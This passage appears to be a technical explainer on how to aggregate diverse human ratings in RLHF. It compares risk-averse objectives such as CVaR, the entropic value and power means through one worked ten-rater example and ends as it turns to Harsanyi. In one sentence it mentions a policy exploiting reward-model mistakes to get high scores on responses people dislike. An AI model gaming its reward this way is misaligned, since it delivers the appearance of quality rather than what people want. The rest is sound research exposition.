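# Risk-averse and risk-neutral objectives in learning from distributions of human preferences

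## What a model trained on human ratings is asked to maximise

People often disagree about how good an AI system's response is, and anyone who trains a system on their judgements has to combine them into one score. A risk-neutral objective scores a response by its average rating, while a risk-averse objective scores it below that average if the ratings are spread out or include very low ones. Both start from the preference distribution, the spread of ratings or utilities that different people give to one response to one prompt.

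Human judgements usually enter a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences over responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score well with the reward model. RLHF drew most of the attention in this area in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. RLHF now largely handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, on which readers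 are likely to differ.

### How judgements become a reward

Developers collect judgements as ratings or as comparisons. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used ratings. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and the reward model learned to predict the scores by minimising squared error. The mean of a set of ratings is the single number with the smallest squared error against them, so a reward model trained this way estimates an average over people.

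Comparisons are the more usual signal. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Some datasets also record how strong the preference is: Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people per pair to choose a point between −3 (the first response is much better) and +3 (the second is much better). The standard way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

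P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Here r is the reward of a response. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Comparison data record how many people chose A over B but not how much each of them liked A, which is one reason the data may not be enough to recover the average rating.

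The formula has one reward per response and no term for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues observe, it assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference, which means an 80–20 split between them can only be noise. Some disagreement is noise, since people don't always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later with their earlier answers hidden, and they made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that every low rating reflects a settled dislike.

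### The expected-reward objective

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy gives to it, and E is the average over both; the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting model π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit those mistakes, and end up with responses that score well and that people would not like.

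The expectation E in this formula is over prompts and responses, not people. The reward r already averages over people, so information about who disagreed with whom is unavailable in later steps. The coefficient β also does not measure risk aversion in the sense used here. A large β is conservative in that it keeps the policy close to its starting model, but it does not affect whether low ratings count for more than high ones.

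### Two responses and ten raters

Suppose ten people rate two responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 10. Response A gets eight 9s and two 1s, an average of 7.4. Response B gets ten 7s, an average of 7.0. If the reward model reproduces these averages, the objective above favours A.

How strongly it does so depends on β. In the exact solution given by Liu and colleagues, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.4, the gap of 0.4 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, A is about 55 times as likely, so a modest difference in averages can nearly eliminate B.

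The case for A is that moving from A to B takes 2 points from each of eight people and gives 6 points to each of two, a loss of 16 against a gain of 12. Someone might still prefer B. A rating of 1 may mean that the reader found the response insulting or that it was dangerous for them, and it isn't obvious that slightly greater satisfaction for eight others makes up for that. The same two people may also lose out on prompt after prompt, so that repeatedly favouring the higher average produces a system that consistently works badly for them. And a person who had to choose before learning which of the ten readers they would be could reasonably prefer a certain 7 to a one-in-five chance of a 1.

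If the system can tell its readers apart, it can give A to the eight and B to the two. Liu and colleagues list personalised rewards of this kind as one possible target, alongside the average, the utility of a subgroup and a robust aggregate. They regard choosing the target as the central statistical challenge here, ahead of fitting a richer model. The system has to choose between A and B only when one response must serve everybody.

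In practice, the two 1s may never reach the reward model. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added two annotators whenever the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, then kept only the three scores that agreed most closely. Under that rule, A would always enter training as a 9.0, because any five of its ten raters include at least three who gave it a 9. The later HelpSteer3-Preference data went through a similar filter. Filtering is useful because noisy scores make a reward model less reliable. Together with clearer guidelines, heavy filtering raised agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 from 0.465 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement. But as the HelpSteer2 team acknowledges, people also differ because they want different things. If their low ratings are removed before training, a risk-averse objective can't take them into account.

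### Four distributions to be cautious about

To call a system risk-averse is to say very little until one adds which distribution the caution applies to. There are at least four candidates:

- The people rating one response, as with A's eight 9s and two 1s.
- The responses that a policy may give to one prompt. Policies sample their text, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next.
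- The prompts, since a policy handles some of them worse than others.
- The reward model's own uncertainty. It learned from a limited number of judgements, and a different batch would have produced somewhat different scores.

Protecting the two raters who hated A requires risk aversion across raters. Suppose the reward model averages the ratings first, scoring A at 7.4 and B at 7.0, and the policy gives each response half of the time. B is now the lower-scoring response, so an objective that puts extra weight on low-scoring responses pushes the policy towards A. Risk aversion across prompts doesn't help either. It makes training concentrate on prompts with low scores, such as one where the best available response averages 4, but A still scores 0.4 higher than B on the original prompt.

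A response that six people rate 7 and four people rate 8 also averages 7.4, the same as A, and no function of that average can distinguish the two. Nor can standard risk measures reverse the order of A and B after averaging. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that requires monotonicity, meaning that a set of outcomes that is at least as good in every case cannot count as riskier. Replacing B with A raises one score and lowers none, so it cannot count as increasing risk.

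An appendix to that paper has a similar list of places where risk can enter: the prompts, the annotators or groups within a prompt, and the sampler that draws pairs of responses for training. It has the opponent where the list above has reward-model uncertainty, because the paper studies a training method in which two policies compete, each scored by how often people would prefer its responses. In the paper's equations, as in the example, caution over annotators or over the opponent changes the policy that training aims at for a given prompt, while caution over prompts changes only which prompts training gives the most weight to.

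Horwitz and colleagues also warn that the order matters when a designer combines two kinds of caution. They make an exception when one of the two steps is a plain average, but this exception looks wrong. Suppose there are two groups of people and two opponents, and each group prefers the policy's response to only one opponent's, a different one for each group. Taking the worse-off group for each opponent and then averaging gives a win rate of 0. Averaging over opponents and then taking the worse-off group gives 0.5, which hides that each group prefers one opponent's response to the policy's.

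Reward-model uncertainty is the easiest of the four to confuse with disagreement, because the two are related. Suppose the ten raters are a sample from a large population with the same 80–20 split over A. The standard error of A's average is then about 1 point, while B's is zero because its ratings have no spread. A cautious designer who subtracts one standard error from each average gets 6.4 for A and 7.0 for B, and picks B. With 1,000 raters, A's standard error falls to about 0.1, so its score rises to 7.3 and the same rule picks A, although a fifth of the people still give it a 1. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound whose main term is a similar penalty, which grows with the spread of the ratings and shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Caution about estimation error can therefore protect a minority when data are scarce, but the protection fades as more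 ratings are collected.

DARC is a method for choosing among candidate responses. Zou and colleagues treat satisfaction with one response as a random quantity that varies over raters. They handle uncertainty about the reward model separately, by combining the scores of three reward models in a way that favours the lowest score. They also report an average over the worst 10% of prompts, which they call CVaR (conditional value at risk, the average of the lowest part of a distribution). Other work applies CVaR to the raters of a single response, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a figure describes the worst prompts or the least satisfied raters.

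### The raters' own attitude to risk

The risk aversion described so far is the designer's, because the designer doesn't know which kind of reader will come next. The ten raters took no gamble, since each of them read a finished response before scoring it. The two who gave A a 1 did so because they disliked it.

When people judge options with uncertain outcomes, their own feelings about risk shape the feedback. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study this for a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Behavioural research finds that people overweight rare bad events and feel losses more strongly than equal gains, a pattern that cumulative prospect theory describes mathematically. Most preference learning instead assumes that people judge a move by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value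 multiplied by its probability.

Tung and colleagues tested the two assumptions in simulation. They simulated 50 outcomes for each of seven robot actions in a range of scenes, then generated comparisons from artificial users who followed either expected utility or prospect theory. In one prospect-theory profile, losses weighed 2.25 times as much as gains. They then measured regret, the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the user's true preferences. When users followed expected utility, the learner that assumed expected utility had the lowest regret. When users followed prospect theory, a learner that modelled prospect theory did substantially better, and the expected-utility learner's regret remained higher as the data grew. The suggested explanation is that a learner that doesn't model risk attitudes can only account for a user's caution by distorting its estimate of how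 much the user values each outcome.

A planner that optimises CVaR makes the robot cautious, but it does not model the caution of the person giving feedback. A designer could want both, but could also count the same caution twice by adding risk aversion to feedback that already contains it. How much this matters with real raters is unknown. Every user in the experiment was simulated, with choices that came from the same family of equations as one of the two learners, so it is roughly as expected that this learner won. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

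## The risk-averse objectives and what a parameter of 0.5 means in each

A designer who wants to protect the two people who gave response A a 1 needs a formula that turns ten ratings into one cautious score. At least six such formulas exist, each with a parameter that sets how cautious it is. With the parameter at 0.5, A scores from about 4.1 to 9, depending on the formula. Response B, with its ten 7s, scores 7 under all six because its raters agree. At 0.5, B therefore scores higher than A under every formula except the median.

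All of these scores are in rating points. A score of 5.8 for A means the formula treats A as equivalent to a response that everybody rates 5.8. The formulas also assume that a rating of 1 means the same thing for everyone. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) say in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that they assume this for simplicity, and the other formulas need the same assumption.

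### CVaR and the low quantile

CVaR at risk level α is the average of the lowest share α of the ratings. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a definition that also works when ratings tie:

CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − R, 0)] }

Here b is a threshold. Ratings above it have no effect, and each point of average shortfall below it subtracts 1/α points from the score. The best threshold is the α quantile of the ratings, which is 9 for A at α = 0.5. The two 1s each fall short by 8, so the average shortfall over ten raters is 1.6, and the score is 9 − 2 × 1.6 = 5.8. Averaging the five lowest ratings (1, 1, 9, 9 and 9) gives the same number.

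At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the lowest rating. A scores 1 for any α up to 0.2, because the lowest fifth of its ratings are all 1s. Above that, its score is 9 − 1.6/α, which reaches 7 and ties with B at α = 0.8. CVaR therefore ranks B higher for every α below 0.8. This takes little caution, because α = 0.8 leaves out only the two most satisfied people.

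*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines CVaR more simply, as the average of all outcomes at or below the α quantile. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary continuously, but the simpler one can go wrong when outcomes tie, as they do here. The 0.5 quantile of A is 9, and all ten ratings are at or below 9, so the simpler definition averages all ten, gives 7.4 and picks A. This matters little in that paper, which deals with the rewards of sampled responses, because those rarely tie. Human ratings on a ten-point scale often do, so code that applied the simpler definition to them could become risk-neutral without anyone noticing.

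A quantile starts from the same cut in the distribution as CVaR. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards by estimating its quantiles. The quantile Q(τ) is usually defined as the lowest rating with at least a share τ of the distribution at or below it. For A, Q(τ) is 1 when τ is 0.2 or less and 9 when τ is higher.

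The 0.5 quantile, or median, of A is therefore 9, which is higher than its average. It would still be 9 if four people had given A a 1. So a 0.5 quantile gives no protection to a group smaller than half of the raters, and it equals the average when the distribution is symmetric. A low quantile can protect a minority, but it doesn't depend on how low the ratings below it are. At τ = 0.25, A would score 9 even if its two critics had given it 0s. No value of τ reproduces the average for every distribution, so quantiles have no risk-neutral setting.

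### The entropic value

Zou and colleagues use the entropic value as their main rule for choosing among responses. With λ as the risk coefficient, it is

V_λ(R) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λR)]

The exponential turns each rating into a penalty that grows quickly as the rating falls. The formula averages these penalties over raters, then uses the logarithm and the division by λ to convert the average back into rating points. At λ = 0.5, a 9 gives a penalty of 0.011 and a 1 gives a penalty of 0.607. The average penalty for A is 0.130, and 93% of it comes from the two people who gave 1s. This average converts to a score of about 4.08.

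As λ approaches 0 the entropic value becomes the average, and as λ grows it approaches the lowest rating. When λ is small, it is close to the average minus λ/2 times the variance. A's variance is 10.24, so this approximation puts the switch from A to B at λ = 0.078. For the exact point, set A's entropic value equal to 7, which gives

0.8 · exp(−2λ) + 0.2 · exp(6λ) = 1

The positive solution is λ ≈ 0.070, and B has the higher entropic value at any larger λ. A setting of 0.5 is about seven times this threshold.

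The risk premium is the average minus the entropic value, or 3.32 points for A. Zou and colleagues offer two further controls on this premium, and 0.5 means something different in each. A cap of 0.5 rules out any response whose premium exceeds half a point, which excludes A, but the cap has no effect if every candidate exceeds it. A penalty weight of 0.5 subtracts half of the premium from the entropic value, which lowers A's score to 2.42.

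Dorka's risk-averse objective is the expected utility E[−exp(−λR)], which is the entropic value without the logarithm and the division. Zou and colleagues note that maximising one is equivalent to maximising the other. That is true when picking a single response, but not when the objective includes a KL penalty. The size of the scores then matters as well as their order, so two projects can report the same λ and β and end up with very different policies. At λ = 0.5, for example, B leads A by 2.92 in entropic value but by 0.10 in expected utility. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.4, as in the earlier example. Training would then make B about 1,500 times as likely as A with the entropic value and about 1.3 times as likely with the expected utility.

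### Standard deviations, blends and power means

A designer can also subtract k standard deviations from the average:

average(R) − k · SD(R)

A's standard deviation is 3.2, so k = 0.5 gives 7.4 − 1.6 = 5.8, which equals A's CVaR at 0.5 by coincidence. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by nine instead of ten, as sample estimates usually are, A scores 5.71. Setting k = 0 is risk-neutral, and B scores higher than A once k exceeds 0.125. The parameter has no natural maximum, and when k is above 2, A scores below 1, which is lower than anyone rated it.

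A more serious problem is that the formula penalises unusually high ratings. Suppose nine people rate response C 7 and one rates it 9. Nobody likes C less than B, and one person likes it more. But C's average is 7.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so at k = 0.5 it scores 6.9 and ranks below B. CVaR at 0.5 scores B and C equally, and the entropic value ranks C higher. Zou and colleagues treat the standard-deviation rule as a convenient substitute for their main objective and don't claim it has the properties of a risk measure such as CVaR.

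A blend combines the average with the lowest rating:

(1 − w) · average(R) + w · min(R)

At w = 0.5, A scores 4.2. The neutral setting is w = 0, the most risk-averse is w = 1, and B scores higher than A once w exceeds 0.0625. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses a less severe objective for image generators, a blend of the average with CVaR. This objective matches the blend above when the CVaR tail shrinks to the single worst outcome. For A, a tail of one fifth is small enough, because the worst fifth of its outcomes are all 1s. If CVaR covers the worst half instead, an equal blend gives A 6.6.

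The blend with the minimum is sensitive to mistakes because one person's rating can determine half of the score. Suppose 1,000 people rate the two responses, with the same 80–20 split on A, and one of them gives B a 1 by mistake. B's blended score falls from 7 to just under 4.0, and A wins with 4.2. The same mistake lowers B's CVaR at 0.5 by only about 0.01. People are inconsistent enough that a large sample probably contains a few such ratings.

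The power mean comes from welfare economics. Bakker and colleagues made an early use of it with language models in 2022. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions:

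W_ε(u) = [ (1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

Here u_i is person i's agreement or rating, n is the number of people, and ε is the inequality aversion. The usual source for ε is the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 article on measuring inequality. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about whose preferences to collect, cites that article. At ε = 0 the formula gives the average rating. At ε = 1 it gives the nth root of the product of the ratings, and as ε grows further it approaches the lowest rating.

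At ε = 0.5, the power mean averages the square roots of A's values, which are eight 3s and two 1s, and squares the result. The average is 2.6, so A scores 6.76. The power mean prefers B when ε exceeds about 0.34, so it prefers B here. But 0.5 is still a mild setting, because one more point for somebody at 1 counts only three times as much as one more point for somebody at 9. Under the entropic value with λ = 0.5, it counts about 55 times as much.

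Bakker and colleagues used the plain average for their main model. They compared welfare functions in a separate evaluation with people and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement.

For the two example responses, the formulas compare as follows:

| Objective | Equals the average at | Approaches the lowest rating as | A's score at 0.5 | Prefers B when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 1 | α falls to 0 | 5.8 | α < 0.8 |
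| Quantile | no setting | τ falls to 0 | 9 | τ ≤ 0.2 |
| Entropic value | λ near 0 | λ grows | 4.08 | λ > 0.07 |
| Average minus k standard deviations | k = 0 | no limit; keeps falling | 5.8 | k > 0.125 |
| Blend of average and minimum | w = 0 | w rises to 1 | 4.2 | w > 0.0625 |
| Power mean | ε = 0 | ε grows | 6.76 | ε > 0.34 |

### CVaR and the entropic value as worst cases

The people who rate responses may not be representative of the people who will read them. Both CVaR and the entropic value have a second form that speaks to this worry, in which the score comes from the least favourable mix of raters within some limit. Ni and Lai give the form for CVaR:

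CVaR_α(R) = min over q of E[q · R], with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

The number q multiplies a rater's ordinary share of the average, so setting q = 1 for everybody gives the plain average. The minimum is taken over all reweightings in which no rater counts for more than 1/α times their ordinary share.

This equals the average of the lowest share α because the weighted average is smallest when the least satisfied rater gets as much weight as the cap allows, then the next least satisfied, and so on. The weight runs out exactly when the lowest share α of raters have all reached the cap, since α × 1/α = 1, which leaves everyone else with a weight of zero.

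At α = 0.5, a rater's weight can at most double. A's two critics go from 20% of the total weight to 40%, and the average becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8. For A, setting α = 0.5 therefore amounts to planning for a readership in which such critics are twice as common as in the sample. At α = 0.8, where the choice switches, a rater's weight can grow by a factor of at most 1.25, which takes the critics to 25% and A's average to exactly 7. Someone who believes that more than a quarter of the real readers would give A a 1 should therefore choose B even if they are risk-neutral.

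Ni and Lai study comparisons that an adversary has flipped. They point out that an error in the estimated reward can do much more damage if it falls among the worst outcomes, because CVaR can multiply the weight of those outcomes by the same factor of 1/α, which is 2 at α = 0.5 and 20 at α = 0.05.

The entropic value replaces the cap with a charge. Zou and colleagues prove that

V_λ(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/λ) · KL(Q ‖ P) }

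where P gives each rater their ordinary share and Q is the altered mix. This KL term measures a change in the mix of raters, so it has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy, which measures a change in the responses. The least favourable Q multiplies each rater's share by exp(−λR) and then divides by Z = E[exp(−λR)] so that the shares sum to one. For that mix, KL(Q ‖ P) = −λ · E_Q[R] − log Z. Multiplying by 1/λ and adding E_Q[R] cancels the averages and leaves −(1/λ) log Z, which is the entropic value.

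With λ = 0.5, A's two critics go from 20% of the total weight to 93%, so each counts for about 4.7 times their ordinary share. The average rating under that mix is 1.55, and the penalty for changing the weights is 2.53. The objective's value is their sum, 4.08, whereas CVaR's 5.8 is simply the average rating under its least favourable mix. A larger λ reduces the penalty for a given change and so allows more extreme mixes. How far a given λ shifts the weights is hard to predict because it depends on the ratings, whereas α fixes the largest possible multiplier from the start.

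The standard-deviation rule also has a worst-case form, which explains why it matches CVaR at 5.8 for response A and why it treats response C oddly. Zou and colleagues measure the change in the mix of raters by chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in weight. With a limit of k² on that divergence, the lowest average is the ordinary average minus k standard deviations, provided that no weight has to go negative. For A at k = 0.5, the weights are 2 for each critic and 0.75 for everybody else. CVaR at 0.5 also doubles the critics' weight, so the scores match, but only because the critics make up exactly a fifth of the raters. For C, the formula gives a weight of −0.5 to the one person who rated it 9, so that person's satisfaction is in effect subtracted, and C falls below B as a result.

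### Which tail and which letter

CVaR comes from finance, where the quantity is often a loss. In papers about rewards, such as Ni and Lai's, α is normally the share of worst outcomes that enters the average, so α = 0.05 is very cautious and α = 1 is neutral. In papers about costs, the parameter is usually the quantile above which costs enter the average, and Liang and Yu describe theirs as close to 1. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) estimated how simulated drivers' route preferences vary, then assigned drivers to riders by minimising the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.95, which is the average cost over the worst 5% of cases.

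Subtracting the parameter from 1 converts it from one convention to the other. The conventions agree only at 0.5, where both average the worst half. At other values, confusing them can change the result. A developer who copies 0.95 from a paper that minimizes cost into a reward formula averages the lowest 95% of ratings, gives A a score of 7.3, and picks it over B. The intended setting, 0.05, gives A a score of 1.

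The papers' notation is also inconsistent. In Bakker and colleagues' formula, α is the inequality aversion, so a larger α makes the objective more cautious. In Liang and Yu's, α sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and λ is the weight on CVaR in their blend. Zou and colleagues use β for the entropic coefficient, while Dorka uses λ for that coefficient and β for the KL penalty on the policy. Without a definition, "α = 0.5" could mean the worst half of the outcomes, a mild aversion to inequality, or a setting unrelated to risk.

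The sign of the coefficient also varies between papers. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines individual rewards using a version of the entropic value whose coefficient has the opposite sign, so that 0 gives the average and minus infinity gives the worst-off person's reward. There, a coefficient of −0.5 gives A the same 4.08 as before, while +0.5 would give the most weight to the highest ratings and give A 8.56.

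Horwitz and colleagues mix two sign conventions in their definition of a risk measure. They require that the measure never rise when outcomes improve, which suits a measure of loss, but also that adding a constant c to every outcome raise the measure by c, which suits a score. These requirements contradict each other when c is positive, so one of the signs must be a mistake. This doesn't affect the calculations on A and B, but anyone who reuses a published setting should first try the formula on a simple example.

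### The settings on normally distributed ratings

If ratings follow a normal distribution, CVaR depends only on their average and standard deviation:

CVaR_α = average − SD · φ(z_α)/α

Here z_α is the α quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is that distribution's density. At α = 0.5, z_α is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399, so CVaR is the average minus 0.80 standard deviations. At α = 0.1, it is the average minus 1.755 standard deviations. A fivefold reduction in α makes the deduction only about 2.2 times as large. Measured by the size of the deduction, α = 0.5 is also more cautious than k = 0.5.

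The entropic value of a normal distribution is exactly the average minus λ/2 times the variance. This deduction grows with the square of the standard deviation, whereas CVaR's grows linearly, so neither α = 0.5 nor λ = 0.5 is always the more cautious setting. When the standard deviation is 1, CVaR deducts 0.80 and the entropic value deducts 0.25. When it is 2, the deductions are 1.60 and 1.00. The two are equal at a standard deviation of about 3.2, and beyond that, when disagreement is strong, the entropic value deducts more.

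Real ratings can be far from normally distributed, which makes these conversions inaccurate. A's standard deviation is 3.2, so the normal formulas predict a score of about 4.8 under both objectives, but the true scores are 5.8 under CVaR and 4.08 under the exponential objective. They differ because A's low ratings come from a small group far below everyone else. CVaR at 0.5 averages the lowest half of the ratings, which includes 9s as well as the 1s, while the exponential penalty comes almost entirely from the 1s.

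### What happens when the rating scale changes

The ratings of A and B run from 1 to 10, but a developer could just as well record them from 0.1 to 1. This doesn't affect the choice that CVaR makes at a given α. Dividing every rating by ten leaves the raters in the same order, so the lowest half contains the same people and their average is a tenth of what it was. A scores 0.58, B scores 0.70, and B still wins. In general, for any positive c,

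CVaR_α(cR) = c · CVaR_α(R)

The corresponding identity for the entropic value, which follows from putting cR into its formula, is

V_λ(cR) = c · V_{cλ}(R)

Stretching the scale by c has the same effect as multiplying the risk coefficient by c. On the 0.1-to-1 scale, λ = 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 0.05 on the original scale, which is below the 0.07 at which the choice switches from A to B. A therefore scores 0.712, above B's 0.700. To restore the original choice with the same margin, the developer would have to set λ to 5. HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale is less than half as wide as the original, so λ = 0.5 on it corresponds to about 0.22 on the original. A published λ is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, as is a cap on the risk premium, which is in rating points.

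Adding a constant to every reward shifts the entropic value, CVaR, the quantile, the standard-deviation rule and the blend by that constant. This is useful with reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. Zou and colleagues recommend the entropic value partly for this reason, saying that learned rewards are often identifiable only up to an affine transformation. But an affine transformation can also change the unit of reward, and with λ fixed, that can change how the entropic value ranks options.

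The power mean has the opposite weakness. Multiplying all ratings by ten leaves its choices unchanged, but adding 5 to each rating can change them. With 5 added, B scores 12 and A scores 12.13 at ε = 0.5, so A wins. Reward models trained on comparisons often produce negative rewards, for which the formula at 0.5 is undefined because it requires the square root of a negative number. Bakker and colleagues could use it because they worked with agreement scores, but a developer applying it to ordinary rewards must first choose a zero point, which can change which option wins.

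CVaR's independence from the scale also covers only changes of unit and zero point, not changes in the relative size of the gaps between ratings. If a designer decided that a 1 on this scale should count as a 5, A's CVaR at α = 0.5 would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 and A would win. The risk level sets how many of the least satisfied people count, but the ratings have to capture how bad their experience was.

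## What theory says about the average given up and the people protected

Choosing B over A lowers the average rating by 0.4 points. With other responses, a risk-averse objective could lower it much more, but the reduction has a limit that a designer can calculate without knowing which response the objective will choose.

### A ceiling on the cost

Let m(y) be the average rating of response y and S(y) its CVaR. Call the response with the highest average M and the response with the highest CVaR C. CVaR never exceeds the average, so m(C) ≥ S(C). And because C has the highest CVaR, S(C) ≥ S(M). Putting the two together gives

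m(M) − m(C) ≤ m(M) − S(M)

The left side is the average lost, and the right side is M's risk premium. At α = 0.5, M is A and C is B, so the ceiling is 7.4 − 5.8 = 1.6, while the actual loss is 0.4. The difference of 1.2 equals the gain in CVaR from choosing B over A (7 instead of 5.8).

Other cases come close to the ceiling. If the alternative to A were a response that everybody rates 5.9, it would still score higher than A on CVaR at 0.5. Choosing it would lower the average by 1.5 points to raise CVaR by 0.1.

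The proof requires only that the score never exceed the average, so it also covers the entropic value, the standard-deviation rule, the blend with the minimum and the power mean. It fails for quantiles because a quantile can exceed the average, as A's median of 9 does. The ceiling varies a lot between scores. At λ = 0.5, A's entropic premium is 3.32, about twice its CVaR premium.

For CVaR, the premium is also at most √((1−α)/α) standard deviations. This follows from the worst-case forms in the previous section. CVaR caps each rater's weight at 1/α, which keeps the chi-squared divergence at or below 1/α − 1, and the standard-deviation rule gives the lowest average possible within that limit. The average lost therefore can't exceed one standard deviation of M's ratings at α = 0.5, or three at α = 0.1.

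Over many prompts, the average loss is at most the average premium of the responses that the risk-neutral objective would have chosen. If the estimated CVaRs are wrong by up to e, this bound rises by 2e. With a KL penalty, the same argument bounds the loss in the penalised objective (the average minus the KL penalty), but the average alone can fall by more than the bound.

### When the two objectives agree

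If all responses have the same risk premium, the risk-averse score is the average minus a constant, and the two objectives rank responses identically. For CVaR and the entropic value, this happens when the ratings of every response have the same spread and shape around their average. Training with a KL penalty then produces the same policy under both objectives, because the same constant is subtracted from every response's score.

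The objectives can agree on the best response under a weaker condition. M remains the choice unless another response has a premium that is lower than M's by more than the gap between their averages. A's average is 0.4 higher than B's, but its premium is 1.6 higher, so the choice changes. The objectives also agree when one response's ratings are at least as high as every other response's at every quantile, however spread out they are.

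Risk aversion can lower the average, as A and B show. If both objectives reach their exact optimum on the same ratings, the risk-averse choice can at best equal the risk-neutral choice's average. Horwitz and colleagues write that their risk-sensitive games are "not a tradeoff", because the cautious policies in their experiments kept their average win rates, but this is not guaranteed in general. A cautious policy that beats the risk-neutral one on average would suggest that the risk-neutral training did not reach its optimum, or that the evaluation measured something other than what training maximised.

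### How small a group α = 0.5 can protect

Suppose 5% of raters give a response a 1 and the rest give it a 10. Its average is 9.55. The lowest half of the ratings is one-tenth 1s and nine-tenths 10s, so its CVaR at 0.5 is 9.1, which is still higher than the CVaR of a response that everyone rates 9.

With 100 raters, the lowest-scoring half contains five people who would gain 8 points from the safer response and 45 who would lose 1 point, so the half would gain 40 points and lose 45. The polarising response has a CVaR of 10 − 0.45/α, which falls below the safer response's 9 only when α is below 0.45. If the critics were 1% of raters instead of 5%, α would have to be below 0.09. The entropic value of the polarising response is 6.6 at λ = 0.5, and it is below 9 at any λ above about 0.175.

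Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, prove a lemma about the same conflict. They study a model that users can steer, for example by asking it to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and they compare two policies over the range of possible requests. A share s of the requests is hard to serve. The robust policy scores u on the easy requests and v on the hard ones, with v no higher than u. The other policy gains Δ on the easy requests and loses Δ on the hard ones. Its expected score is higher by

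(1 − s)Δ − sΔ = (1 − 2s)Δ

and its worst score is lower by Δ. An expectation objective therefore sacrifices the hard requests whenever they make up less than half of the total, while a worst-case objective protects them whatever their share.

The threshold of one half assumes that the gain and the loss are equal. With a gain of g and a loss of l, the threshold is g/(g + l). For A and B, where eight people gain 2 and two lose 6, it is a quarter, and A's critics are below it at a fifth of the group. CVaR lies between the lemma's two objectives. For the lemma's pair of policies, it favours the robust one when α is below 2s, where s is the hard region's share of requests. At α = 0.5, it protects a hard region only if the region covers more than a quarter of requests. Protecting a region that covers 5% requires α below 0.1.

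The lemma assumes that serving one region makes the policy worse for the other. Lee and colleagues also prove that if one steerable policy comes within some margin of the best possible score for every request, it comes within the same margin of the best worst-case value. The same reasoning applies to the average, so in that case the choice between the two objectives matters little. But they note that a policy can be optimal in the worst case without being good for every request. Once the lowest score is as high as possible, improvements elsewhere don't change the value of a pure worst-case objective.

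Protecting a small group also requires enough data from it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined MaxMin-RLHF, a method that learns one reward model per group and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. As the minority's share of the data shrank, its scores got worse, although the objective in principle gives that group full priority. Group averages also hide disagreement within groups. If A's raters form two groups of five, each with one critic, both groups average 7.4 and neither looks badly served. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) uses averages of this kind to derive bounds on risk-averse welfare for individuals, since the averages don't determine its exact value.

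### The case for adding up utilities

Knowing how much of the average is given up to protect people doesn't settle whether the protection is worthwhile. The best-known argument for the plain sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He began his 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that the older idea of welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived economists' criticism. He then derived the sum from premises about choice under uncertainty.

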